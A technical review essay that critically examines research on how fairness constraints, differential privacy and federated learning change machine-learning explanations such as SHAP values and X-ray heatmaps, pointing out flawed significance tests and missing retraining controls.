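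## Clinical and criminal-justice models before and after a fairness constraint

Hospitals and courts may want to replace a model that predicts well overall if it makes more mistakes about one racial group than another. Developers can retrain it under a fairness constraint, which limits how far the groups' error rates may differ. The new model's explanations may then differ from the ones doctors know. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) measured this change in three datasets and concluded that fairness constraints can significantly alter the ranking of features, sometimes differently for Black and non-Black people. Their significance test doesn't support that conclusion, although some of their other figures are informative.

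### Equalized odds

Their constraint was equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y)

to be the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Here Ŷ is the model's yes-or-no prediction, Y the true outcome and A the group. A model that predicts infections must therefore flag the same share of infected children in each group, and the same share of healthy children. Suppose it flags 60% of infected Black children and 45% of other infected children, and 20% and 15% of the healthy ones. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and Anderson and Visweswaran report the larger of the two.

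An older criterion, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group regardless of the true outcomes, so even a perfect model fails it if infections are more common in one group. A perfect model satisfies equalized odds, but as Hardt and colleagues note, so does a model that gives everyone the same answer.

### How the algorithm imposes the constraint

Anderson and Visweswaran used exponentiated gradient reduction, an algorithm by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes it as an exchange between a learner and an auditor. The auditor gives each constraint a penalty weight λₖ, and the learner trains a classifier that minimises

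error + Σ λₖ · (violation of constraint k)

The auditor then raises the weights of the constraints that the classifier still violates, and the learner trains again. The method is named for the way these weights grow exponentially with the accumulated violations, up to a fixed total.

The learner needs no special software, because the penalties only change how much each training record counts. For example, suppose a dataset is divided equally between two groups and two outcomes, and the classifier flags too few infected Black children. If the constraint this violates has a penalty weight of 0.1, missing an infected Black child counts as 1.2 errors instead of 1, and missing any other infected child counts as 0.8.

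The result is a mixture of the classifiers from different rounds. Anderson and Visweswaran used Microsoft's Fairlearn software. According to its documentation, Fairlearn picks one classifier at random for each prediction, so the same patient can get a different answer on a second run.

This makes it unclear what the SHAP values describe, and the paper doesn't specify whether they explain the whole mixture or one classifier in it. Anderson and Visweswaran used TreeSHAP for tree models and DeepSHAP, an approximation for neural networks, and both explain a single model. Suppose half the mixture's weight is on a classifier that uses only the child's temperature and half on one that uses only previous infections. An explanation of the first classifier would attribute everything to temperature, while an explanation of the mixture would attribute half to it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues also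 describe a grid search that produces one ordinary classifier, which would have avoided the problem.

### Accuracy and fairness in the three datasets

The infection data came from feverish children aged two or under at a hospital in Pittsburgh. Researchers had used the data to build UTICalc, a urinary tract infection risk calculator whose original version included race. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The third dataset covers 24,468 patients with an irregular heartbeat who took blood thinners, 2.3% of whom had a major bleed within a year.

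For each dataset, Anderson and Visweswaran trained four kinds of model with and without the constraint. The table gives both sets of results on test data. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged people who are true cases) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags).

| Model | Infection, accuracy | Infection, F1 | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, F1 | Bleeding, accuracy |
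|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| XGBoost | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.42 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Neural network | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.02 | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The constraint reduced the equalized-odds gap across the four models from 0.29–0.54 to 0.03–0.16 on the infection data, and from 0.31–0.40 to 0.03–0.07 on COMPAS. On the bleeding data, the gap was at most 0.08 before the constraint.

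The infection network achieved this by making the same prediction for almost every child. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged five of the 387 children in the test set, two of them correctly, and missed 136 of the 138 infections. A model that flagged nobody would have had the same accuracy of 0.64. A single failed training run can't establish Anderson and Visweswaran's inference that only a poor network could satisfy the constraint. On the same data, the constrained random forest still had an F1 score of 0.54.

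In the bleeding results, the accuracy, precision and recall of the logistic regression imply that about half of the 15,959 test records, or roughly 7,900, were bleeds, but the whole cohort had only about 560. The researchers must have repeated or synthesised records of patients who bled. If they did this before splitting the training and test data, records from the same patients could appear in both, which might explain why the random forest reached an accuracy of 0.99 and logistic regression only 0.68.

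### A test of the wrong hypothesis

To compare explanations, Anderson and Visweswaran ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and calculated the rank correlation between the unconstrained and constrained models. The table gives this correlation for everyone, then separately for Black and non-Black people.

| Model | Infection (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
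| Logistic regression | 0.96 (0.89, 0.96) | 0.95 (0.97, 0.90) | 0.96 (0.96, 0.95) |
| Random forest | 0.93 (0.96, 0.86) | 0.85 (0.72, 0.87) | 0.93 (0.94, 0.84) |
| XGBoost | 0.82 (0.82, 0.89) | 0.88 (0.87, 0.80) | 0.95 (0.95, 0.82) |
| Neural network | 0.61 (0.57, 0.75) | 0.67 (0.80, 0.70) | 0.91 (0.92, 0.76) |

Anderson and Visweswaran then tested each correlation against the null hypothesis that it is zero. A small p-value is evidence that the two rankings are related. A large p-value doesn't show that they differ, since the test can miss even a strong relationship when there are few features. Anderson and Visweswaran nevertheless treat large p-values as evidence that the rankings differ, and mark those correlations as significant changes.

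The usual test statistic is t = ρ · √((d − 2)/(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the rank correlation and d the number of features. The number of patients doesn't appear in it. This table gives the correlation needed to reach each significance level:

| Features | For p < 0.01 | For p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 210 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Applying these thresholds to the correlations and feature counts reproduces every mark in the paper, so the marks add no further information. For example, the random forest's correlation of 0.86 for non-Black children has a p-value of about 0.013, which is above 0.01, so the paper reports a significant change at the 0.01 level. The bleeding network's correlation of 0.76 for non-Black patients has a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, so the paper calls that ranking stable. Yet with 210 features, a correlation of 0.76 means a root-mean-square change in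 rank of about 42 places.

A stricter significance level also makes it easier to declare a change, when it should make it harder. With seven features, a correlation of 0.96 means two neighbouring features swapped ranks, and 0.93 means two such pairs did. At the 0.001 level, the paper counts two swaps as a significant difference.

### What the correlations still support

The correlations remain useful as descriptions. Logistic regression had the highest overall correlation in every dataset, never below 0.95, and the neural network had the lowest. Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that complex models' explanations change more under a fairness constraint.

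But retraining alone could produce the same pattern. Logistic regression normally has one best solution, which retraining finds again. A neural network starts from random weights, and Caraker and colleagues found that a new seed reordered far more pairs of features in networks than in boosted trees. Anderson and Visweswaran report no comparison with unconstrained models retrained on a different seed, so the correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 could be partly or even mostly due to chance in training.

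The XGBoost results are better evidence, because changing the seed doesn't change XGBoost's ranking with default settings. If Anderson and Visweswaran kept those defaults, the correlations of 0.82 on infections and 0.88 on COMPAS reflect the constraint or the algorithm that imposed it.

The infection network's 0.61 has little practical meaning, because no hospital would use a model that misses 136 of 138 infections. The COMPAS network also lost nine percentage points of accuracy. But lower accuracy doesn't always change the feature ranking much. Logistic regression lost nine points on the infection data too, and only two adjacent features in the ranking swapped.

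The differences between racial groups are hard to interpret. The rankings changed more for Black children in three of the four models on the infection data, and more for non-Black defendants in three of the four on COMPAS. Single training runs could easily produce such a mixed pattern. In three of the four models on the bleeding data, the overall correlations are close to those for Black patients and well above those for non-Black patients. An average over all patients should resemble the larger group, so if most of the patients were not Black, the figures for the two groups may have been swapped.

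### The missing control

A proper comparison would train perhaps 25 models without the constraint and 25 with it, using different seeds but the same training records, background data and SHAP settings. Let r₁ be the average rank correlation between two unconstrained models, r₂ the average between two constrained models, and r₁₂ the average between one of each. The effect of the constraint is then

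(r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂

If the averages were 0.65, 0.63 and 0.61, the effect would be 0.03, and nearly all of the disagreement would come from retraining. If they were 0.95, 0.93 and 0.61, the effect would be 0.33, and the constraint would be responsible for most of the disagreement. To test the relevant null hypothesis, that the constraint makes no difference, the researchers could randomly reassign the labels "constrained" and "unconstrained" among the 50 models thousands of times and count how often the effect was at least as large as the one observed.

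The constrained models need retraining too, because they may vary more than the unconstrained ones. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models that disagree, cites evidence that fairness constraints can increase this disagreement, but also reports an argument that they don't have to.

A second control would separate the effect of the fairness constraint from that of reweighting the data. Under equalized odds, the grid search by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues gives each training record a weight that depends only on its group and outcome. Researchers could shuffle the group labels among records with the same outcome before assigning the weights. The model would then train on equally uneven weights unrelated to race. If its ranking changed as much as the constrained model's, the change would not be due to fairness.

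The fairness gap should also be measured over repeated runs. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports that Ganesh and colleagues found group fairness varied substantially between training runs. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) measured fairness over five seeds against an improvement threshold set in advance. No strength of its fairness penalty reduced the disparity below that of the ordinary model. A single run might have shown a reduction by chance, and any change in the explanations would then have looked like a side effect of making the model fairer.

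### When an explanation ought to change

Even with these controls, a large effect would not show that the explanations are unstable. A fairness constraint is supposed to change how the model makes predictions, for example by stopping it from using a defendant's neighbourhood, and a faithful explanation should reflect that change.

Whether the explanation should change also depends on how the developers achieve fairness. Hardt and colleagues keep the original risk score and set different cut-offs for each group, randomizing some decisions where necessary. SHAP values for the score therefore stay the same, but SHAP values for the final decision change because the decision now depends on the person's group.

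*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) gives an example of a change that the developers wanted. It applies this kind of correction to a model that predicts income from census data. It uses Shapley values to divide a measure based on the true positive rate, first between men and women and then among the features. After the correction, the features' contributions for men and women were closer together.

Other changes are side effects that developers may not want. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, describe a lender whose interest rate is β₀ − x₁ − z, where x₁ is salary and z represents race. If a developer deletes race from the data and trains a linear model on the rest, the influence of race moves to postcode. The model becomes β₀ − x₁ − r · x₂, where x₂ represents postcode and r is its correlation with race.

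They found that exponentiated gradient reduction can even shift influence to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on x₂, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. As they increased the correlation between the protected attribute and an irrelevant feature x₁, the constrained models relied more on x₁. A simple linear case shows why. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with each other but each has a correlation of 0.5 with race, the best linear prediction of x₂ that is uncorrelated with race is

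0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁

The second term cancels the first term's correlation with race. An explanation that assigns half the attribution to x₁ is faithful to this model, even though x₁ is irrelevant to the outcome, and a reviewer can see from it exactly what the constraint has done.

To strengthen the racial bias in the COMPAS data, Grabowicz and colleagues removed 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended, then trained logistic regression models in 30 trials. Exponentiated gradient reduction again failed to preserve the influence of the features most closely associated with race (age and number of previous offences). This is consistent with Anderson and Visweswaran's correlation of 0.95 for logistic regression on COMPAS. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the attributions, so previous offences could lose half their influence and still rank first.

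Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, found that a fairness constraint spread influence over more features. They simulated loan applicants in two groups, one of which was generally wealthier and more likely to have a job, and varied the bias in approvals and the sizes of the groups. They compared boosted-tree classifiers with and without a demographic parity constraint, using a form of Shapley value that also measures the joint effect of pairs of features. In the least biased simulation, loan history dominated the unconstrained model's explanation, but the constrained model also gave weight to many other features. In the most biased simulation, the loan amount lost much of its influence under the constraint, but the strongest pair of features kept its influence.

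The evidence for this is thin. Inácio and colleagues show plots for one randomly chosen applicant in each setting and say the pattern holds in most cases, without giving a count. The spreading of influence may also have little to do with fairness. Exponentiated gradient reduction returns a mixture of classifiers, and averaging models that rely on different features spreads influence regardless of the constraint. The control with shuffled group labels, applied to a mixture of the same size, would help distinguish the two explanations.

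### Equal decisions for unequal reasons

A rank correlation shows how far an explanation moved, but not whether the model now treats the groups more alike. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, propose a measure for that. They copy each person's record, change only the protected attribute, such as sex, and explain both versions. Explanation Difference is the total absolute change in the attributions, averaged over n people:

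EDiff = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |φⱼ(xᵢ, A = 0) − φⱼ(xᵢ, A = 1)|

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and xᵢ is the rest of person i's record. Suppose a man and a woman with identical finances both get a loan. The man's attributions are 0.30 for income and 0.10 for education, and the woman's are 0.10 and 0.30. Each pair sums to 0.40, so the model gives them equal scores, but EDiff is 0.40.

Measures based only on outputs can miss such differences. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) points out that positive and negative differences between groups cancel when a model adds up its features' contributions. If one feature favours men by 0.30 and another favours women by 0.28, the gap in the average score is only 0.02. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) found that several training methods had the same equalized-odds gap of 0.023 on COMPAS, but their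 explanation disparities differed more than fivefold.

Germino and colleagues compared nine methods on nine datasets, using ten splits of the data, and averaged each method's rank. The table compares the average ranks of exponentiated gradient reduction and an ordinary neural network. The best possible rank is 1.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 6.59 | 3.91 |
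| Equalized odds | 6.09 | 3.61 |
| Explanation Difference | 6.05 | 6.96 |

The constraint made the decisions more equal, but the reasons for them apparently became less equal, though the ranks don't show by how much. In one law school example, a network trained by a different fairness method had an EDiff of 0.43, compared with 0.03 for one that Germino and colleagues trained partly to minimise EDiff. The pass rates that the two models predicted for men and women differed by less than 0.003. Germino and colleagues chose this example to show a large contrast, so it isn't typical.

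EDiff compares two explanations of one model, so a hospital measuring the effect of a fairness constraint would have to calculate EDiff both before and after applying the constraint. The score also depends on the explainer. Germino and colleagues used FastSHAP, a neural network that learns to estimate SHAP values quickly, and its errors can raise or lower the score.

A more serious limitation is that EDiff changes only the protected attribute. If the model doesn't use that attribute as an input, it receives the same inputs for both versions of each record, so EDiff is zero. The lender in the example by Grabowicz and colleagues would get this perfect score after deleting race from its data, even though it now charges people more for living in certain postcodes.

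## Differential privacy and several constraints applied together

A hospital that wants its model to treat groups of patients fairly usually has to protect their records as well. Trained models can leak their training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's X-ray uses the model's outputs to work out whether that X-ray was in the training set, which could reveal where the patient was treated. Manna and Sett point out in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) that explanations can also help the attacker. The standard defence, differential privacy, adds noise. Noise added during training changes the model that the explainer describes.

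### Clipping and noise

A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero and the attacker starts with even odds, the attacker guesses correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 52.5% for a budget of 0.1, 73% for 1 and 99.9% for 7. These are worst cases, and Manna and Sett cite evidence that budgets of 7 or more still stop existing attacks.

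The usual way to train a private neural network is DP-SGD, which Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes as an update to the parameters θ:

θ ← θ − λ · [ (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) · ξ ], with clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on record i with respect to the parameters, λ is the learning rate, B is the number of records in the batch and ξ is a vector of standard normal noise. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C, so no record can move the average by more than C/B, and the noise hides that movement.

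With σ = 1, batches of 128 images and 21 million parameters (about the size of ResNet-34), the noise vector at each step is about 36 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction each time and mostly cancels over many steps, but some of it stays in the final parameters, which an explainer uses to compute its attributions. If the explainer has no random step, it will still return the same heatmap on every rerun, because the finished model no longer changes. A second private training run would draw new noise and produce a different model, so private training can reduce retraining stability but not rerun stability.

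Clipping also scales down large gradients, so a record whose gradient is five times the limit counts for a fifth of what it otherwise would. Cresswell explains that groups that are rare or hard to predict tend to have larger gradients, so clipping reduces their influence most. A feature that matters mainly for patients in these groups could lose attribution after private training. Averaging over many private models would not restore the lost attribution, because clipping biases them all in the same direction.

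Noise can also enter before or after training. The table assumes an explainer with no random step of its own.

| Where the noise enters | Does a rerun on the same input change? | What the guarantee protects |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | No | Each record or text, even from the people training the model |
| Each training step | No | Each training record |
| The finished explanation | Yes | The explanation itself |

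Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, added the noise to the data by using three differentially private programs to rewrite film reviews, news articles and customer reviews. They then trained language models on the rewritten texts. They usually found a trade-off between privacy and the faithfulness of explanations, but the two were compatible in some configurations. They warn against comparing the three programs because each applies its privacy budget to a different unit. The budgets were 1 to 3 per word, 118 to 165 per token and 500 to 1,500 per document.

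Once a model is differentially private, anyone can compute any number of explanations from it without weakening the guarantee, provided the explanations use nothing else from the training data. SHAP breaks this condition if its background records come from the training set.

Adding noise to a finished explanation, by contrast, uses up more of the privacy budget with every noisy copy. Averaging 25 copies of a heatmap, each with a budget of 4, cuts the noise to a fifth but raises the total budget to 100. Averaging makes Kernel SHAP more accurate, but here it would undo the privacy protection. A hospital would have to add the noise once and store the result.

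### Chest X-rays with and without privacy

Manna and Sett tested whether a private model's explanations could be used in place of an ordinary model's. They trained three convolutional networks, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-v2, to classify chest X-rays as pneumonia, tuberculosis or normal, with 2,000 images of each class. Each network had an ordinary version and six private versions, with privacy budgets of 0.4, 0.7, 1, 4, 7 and 10. They then compared five explainers on the images for which the ordinary and private versions predicted the same class.

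The ordinary networks were about 96% accurate. Manna and Sett report that most of the private ones nearly matched them, but that the private and ordinary versions agreed on more than half of their predictions in only about 70% of cases. These figures conflict, since two models that are each 96% accurate must agree on at least 92% of their predictions. Either one figure is wrong or "agreement" means something else here.

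Before correlating two heatmaps, Manna and Sett checked how many pixels had opposite signs, and allowed at most 15%. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP failed on every image, with more than 45% of signs differing, compared with about 50% for two random maps. Grad-CAM failed on 30 to 40% of the images. Plain gradients could not fail, because Manna and Sett used their absolute values. SmoothGrad may have passed for the same reason.

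For the explainers that passed, Kendall's tau over the pixels that were positive in both heatmaps never averaged above 0.32 for any explainer, class, network or budget. At 0.32, about 66% of pixel pairs are in the same order in both maps, compared with 50% by chance. For normally distributed values, this corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.47, so the best cases show a weak relationship. On CIFAR-10, the averages were at most 0.3.

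To find the cause, Manna and Sett compared the networks' activations layer by layer with a version of centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 for equivalent activations. The networks were nearly alike in the early layers but not in the later ones. In EfficientNet with a privacy budget of 10, the score fell from 0.94 in the first group of layers to 0.44 in the last. Using a statistical test, they found a relation between the two networks in almost every layer for the activations, but in almost none for the gradients of the output with respect to those activations, which gradient-based explainers use. They conclude that these explainers are incompatible with private models.

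But failing to detect a relationship is weak evidence that none exists, especially for gradients with thousands of dimensions and a test set of only 600 images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the same test did find a relationship in all but the last two or three layers of ResNet-34 at budgets of 4 and 7. It found none in ResNet-34 at a budget of 10, where the noise is weakest, and none in DenseNet-121 at any budget.

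The similarity scores also cast doubt on the noise as the main cause. In the last group of EfficientNet layers, the score was 0.44 at privacy budgets of both 10 and 0.4, and it stayed between 0.39 and 0.47 at the budgets in between. If the noise were the main reason the networks differed, a budget 25 times smaller should have visibly changed the score.

Ordinary retraining could cause much of the disagreement, but neither Manna and Sett nor Anderson and Visweswaran measured its effect. The private networks also trained for 50 epochs, while the ordinary ones needed only 13 to 16 to pass 95% accuracy. A better experiment would train four networks for the same time: the original, one with a new seed, one with a new seed and gradient clipping, and one with a new seed, clipping and added noise.

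Manna and Sett propose keeping the ordinary model and adding noise to its heatmaps. They average each heatmap over blocks of b × b pixels and add Laplace noise with a scale of

255n/(b²ε)

where n is the largest number of pixels by which two heatmaps may differ and still be hard to tell apart. With their preferred values of b = 14 and n = 16, a budget of 4 gives a scale of 5.2 grey levels out of 255. The structural similarity between the noisy and original heatmaps averaged 0.43 to 0.56, depending on the explainer and disease. The physicians they consulted preferred Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, the two explainers that had failed the sign test.

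The noise is this mild only because the guarantee covers changes to a limited number of pixels. Adding one patient to the training data could change all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 heatmap. Covering every pixel would require n = 50,176 and a noise scale of 16,320 grey levels, which would hide the heatmap completely.

### Federated learning combined with differential privacy

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the parameters to a central server. The server averages the copies and returns the result for another round. The parameters can still leak information, so hospitals may also make their local training differentially private.

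Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, trained models with differential privacy, with federated learning, with both and with neither. They used six image and five time-series datasets, seven architectures and nine explainers. They simulated federated learning by dividing each dataset into similar parts, whereas patients often differ considerably between real hospitals.

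Differential privacy alone usually gave the worst explanations. Its heatmaps were grainier in every domain, and it almost always came last on a deletion test. Federated learning alone did about as well as ordinary training. Combining the two usually gave smoother heatmaps than differential privacy alone. On synthetic images, where the researchers knew which shapes determined the class, the combination also placed more attribution on those shapes.

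Input stability followed the same order for time series, with ordinary and federated training best, then the combination, then differential privacy alone. Cresswell suggests that private training may do worse because it produces less smooth decision boundaries, and Khan and colleagues had found that smoother models have more stable explanations. But with the ConvNeXt architecture, the two private settings did best on every type of image except medical ones, so the effect depends on the model.

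Averaging is a plausible statistical explanation for the benefit of the combination. If four hospitals add independent noise and the server averages their parameters, the standard deviation of the noise halves. However, each hospital has fewer records and needs more noise per step for the same privacy budget, so the combination could increase or decrease the noise overall. Saifullah and colleagues also had to raise the budget for two of the time-series datasets to get adequate accuracy from the combination, so some of the improvement there may come from weaker privacy.

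Their infidelity results are less informative than the others. They rescaled every heatmap to mean zero and standard deviation one, then tested it with noise of standard deviation 0.003. For a colour image with 150,528 values, the squared change that any such heatmap predicts averages 150,528 × 0.003² = 1.35. Much of the score may therefore be the same for good and bad heatmaps.

Kernel SHAP and occlusion lost the least smoothness under differential privacy, and Saifullah and colleagues recommend such methods when an application needs both privacy and explanations. But these explainers work on patches, which cancels fine noise by design, and the researchers also note that occlusion's heatmaps often changed considerably. A smoother heatmap is easier to read, but it may have changed as much as a noisier one.

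The 128 models include only one for each combination of dataset, architecture and setting, so the effect of privacy is again mixed with that of retraining, as Saifullah and colleagues acknowledge. On one anomaly-detection dataset, even the heatmaps from the two private settings correlated poorly with each other. This would be expected if each private run reached a different solution, but not if privacy moved every model in the same direction.

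### Groups whose explanations are less stable

Explanations can be less reliable for some groups than for others. Cresswell cites work by Dai and colleagues, who found that explanations of neural networks often describe the model less accurately for some groups. Popoola and Sheppard, in *GESD*, ask the same question about input stability. Their measure, Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity (GESD), starts with the average of a person's SHAP and LIME attributions, E(x). It compares this list with the lists for altered copies x̃, which have slight noise in some features and a standard value, such as the mean, in others:

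Δ(x) = average over copies of Σⱼ |Eⱼ(x) − Eⱼ(x̃)|

S(x) = 1/(1 + Δ(x))

GESD = |S₀ − S₁|

S₀ and S₁ are the average stability scores of two groups, such as men and women. If the attributions change by 0.10 in total for every man and 0.20 for every woman, the scores are 0.909 and 0.833, and GESD is 0.076. For more than two groups, the measure is the variance of the group averages.

GESD does not measure whether explanations are stable. Stability scores of 0.40 and 0.40 give a perfect GESD of zero, while 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.05. Like other measures based on raw distances, GESD is also lower when attributions are small. A flatter model that made every attribution in the example ten times smaller would cut GESD from 0.076 to 0.010, and a model that gave everyone the same output score would have a GESD of zero.

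Explanations could also be equally stable for two groups but give them quite different reasons. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), defines a fair explanation as one whose distribution does not depend on the protected attribute among people who are alike in every relevant respect. A lender whose explanations always cited income for men and marital status for women could have a perfect GESD and still violate that definition.

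### Optimising accuracy, fairness and stability together

Popoola and Sheppard use GESD as one of three objectives in a method called FEU (Fairness–Explainability–Utility). The other two are AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and the demographic parity gap. A genetic algorithm trains many small neural networks with different learning rates, numbers of epochs and decision thresholds. It keeps and recombines the settings of networks that no other network beats across the three objectives. Popoola and Sheppard then choose the candidate whose worst weighted shortfall on any objective is smallest.

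They compared FEU with three existing fairness methods: adversarial training, the reductions approach that Anderson and Visweswaran used, and reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts. The table gives AUC and then GESD.

| Dataset | FEU | Adversarial | Reductions | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.72, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.05 | 0.63, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.01 |
| School grades, Portuguese | 0.94, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.02 | 0.92, 0.01 |
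| School grades, maths | 0.91, 0.004 | 0.94, 0.07 | 0.86, 0.003 | 0.93, 0.002 |
| Recidivism | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.93, 0.007 |

Reweighing matched or beat FEU on GESD in all four datasets, although it is not designed to equalise explanations. It was used with logistic regression, and that choice of model may have mattered more than the fairness method. Adversarial training is a closer comparison because, like FEU, it used a neural network, and FEU had a smaller gap every time. But Popoola and Sheppard did not run the same search without GESD, so the improvement could come from trying many settings. They also scored the candidates on test data, which may have inflated FEU's results.

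The paper's main results show only how the gap between groups changed, not average stability. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Popoola and Sheppard say they used the variance formula in the evaluation, while their algorithm uses the absolute difference for two groups. A GESD of 0.01 means a difference of 0.01 under the absolute difference formula and 0.20 under the variance formula.

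The explainer also affects the conclusion. On the recidivism data, tests for a difference between the two groups gave these p-values:

| Model | SHAP | LIME | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| FEU | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Popoola and Sheppard see this as a reason to combine explainers, since one may detect instability that another misses. But LIME showed a difference in both models and SHAP showed none in either, so part of that difference may come from LIME itself. Running LIME repeatedly on unaltered records would show whether its sampling noise is larger for one group.

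### Several protected attributes

A model can treat women and men alike, and white and other defendants alike, while treating white women differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, therefore compare every combination of protected attributes. Because small groups give unreliable averages, the researchers pull each group's score towards the overall average for people with the same true outcome. The original score of a group of n people gets weight n/(n + λ), where λ sets the strength of the correction. Their measure, Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity (MESD), is a weighted average of the gaps between pairs of groups, counting only pairs that include one of the least stable groups.

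They also rescale each list of attributions before comparing them, so a flatter model can't score well just because its attributions are small. The printed formula defines stability as a distance, so a higher value means less stability, but in the text, scores near 1 count as stable. The results make sense only under the text's interpretation.

The accompanying search, UEF, also adjusts dropout and the penalty on large weights. Its MESD was the lowest on all three datasets: 0.003 against 0.004 to 0.005 on German Credit, 0.05 against 0.06 to 0.09 on Adult Income, and 0.02 against 0.12 to 0.21 on recidivism. For the recidivism data, Popoola and Sheppard also published each group's stability:

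| Group | UEF | Reweighing | Reductions | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| White men | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Other men | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Other women | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Here stability under UEF was higher overall as well as more equal between groups. Average stability across the four groups was 0.91 for UEF and 0.84 for each of the other methods, and no group was less stable under UEF. This is the best evidence in either paper that joint optimisation can help everyone, but it comes from one dataset.

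The cause may be a stronger penalty on large weights rather than the joint objective. Meyer and colleagues found that penalising large weights makes explanations more stable after retraining, and UEF can select a stronger penalty. A search over the same settings that optimised only accuracy and outcome fairness might do as well.

One of the published numbers must also be wrong or come from a different run. The reductions method has an MESD of 0.21 on recidivism, but its most and least stable groups differ by only 0.16. MESD is a weighted average of the gaps between groups, so it cannot exceed the largest gap.

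### Why a constraint could push either way

A constraint changes which models training can produce. Researchers can study this effect using the Rashomon set, the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, calculated how much fairness can vary within this set when models must also be sparse, meaning that they use few features or rules. They used an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest fairness values and prove that no such model falls outside that range, without having to list every model.

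One of their tests used scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each feature, on the Taiwanese credit card data that Lin and Wang also studied. The table gives the lowest and highest possible differences between the shares of men and women predicted to default (men minus women), averaged over five samples of 500 customers. The allowance is a percentage of the gap between the best model's error and the error of always predicting the more common outcome.

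| Allowed extra error | Up to 15 non-zero coefficients | Up to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.160 to 0.059 | No model qualifies |
| 5% | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.098 to −0.017 |
| 10% | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.124 to −0.009 |
| 20% | −0.236 to 0.137 | −0.176 to 0.053 |

With a 5% allowance, the stricter sparsity limit cut the width of the range from 0.262 to 0.081. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a scoring system with at most nine coefficients and a 10% allowance must predict default more often for women, but this is true only on average. The upper limit of −0.009 has a standard deviation of 0.108 across the five samples, so it must have been above zero in at least one of them. Sparsity mattered much less for decision diagrams, a type of flowchart. With a 1% allowance, the range was −0.279 to 0.193 with seven decision points and −0.272 to 0.181 with four.

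Langlade and colleagues did not measure explanations, so any link to explanation stability is an inference. If the accuracy threshold stays the same, adding a constraint can only remove models from the set. The largest disagreement between two models' explanations therefore cannot grow, but the average can. Suppose eight of ten models rank income first and two rank the debt ratio first. Two models drawn at random, with replacement, disagree 32% of the time. If a constraint excludes six of the eight income models, two models drawn the same way from the remaining four disagree 50% of the time.

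Sparsity could cause this kind of problem for income and the debt ratio. A model that can use both might divide the attribution equally after every retraining, but one limited to a single feature would assign all of it to whichever feature that run selected. A model with fewer features is easier to read, but its explanation may be more likely to change when the lender retrains it.

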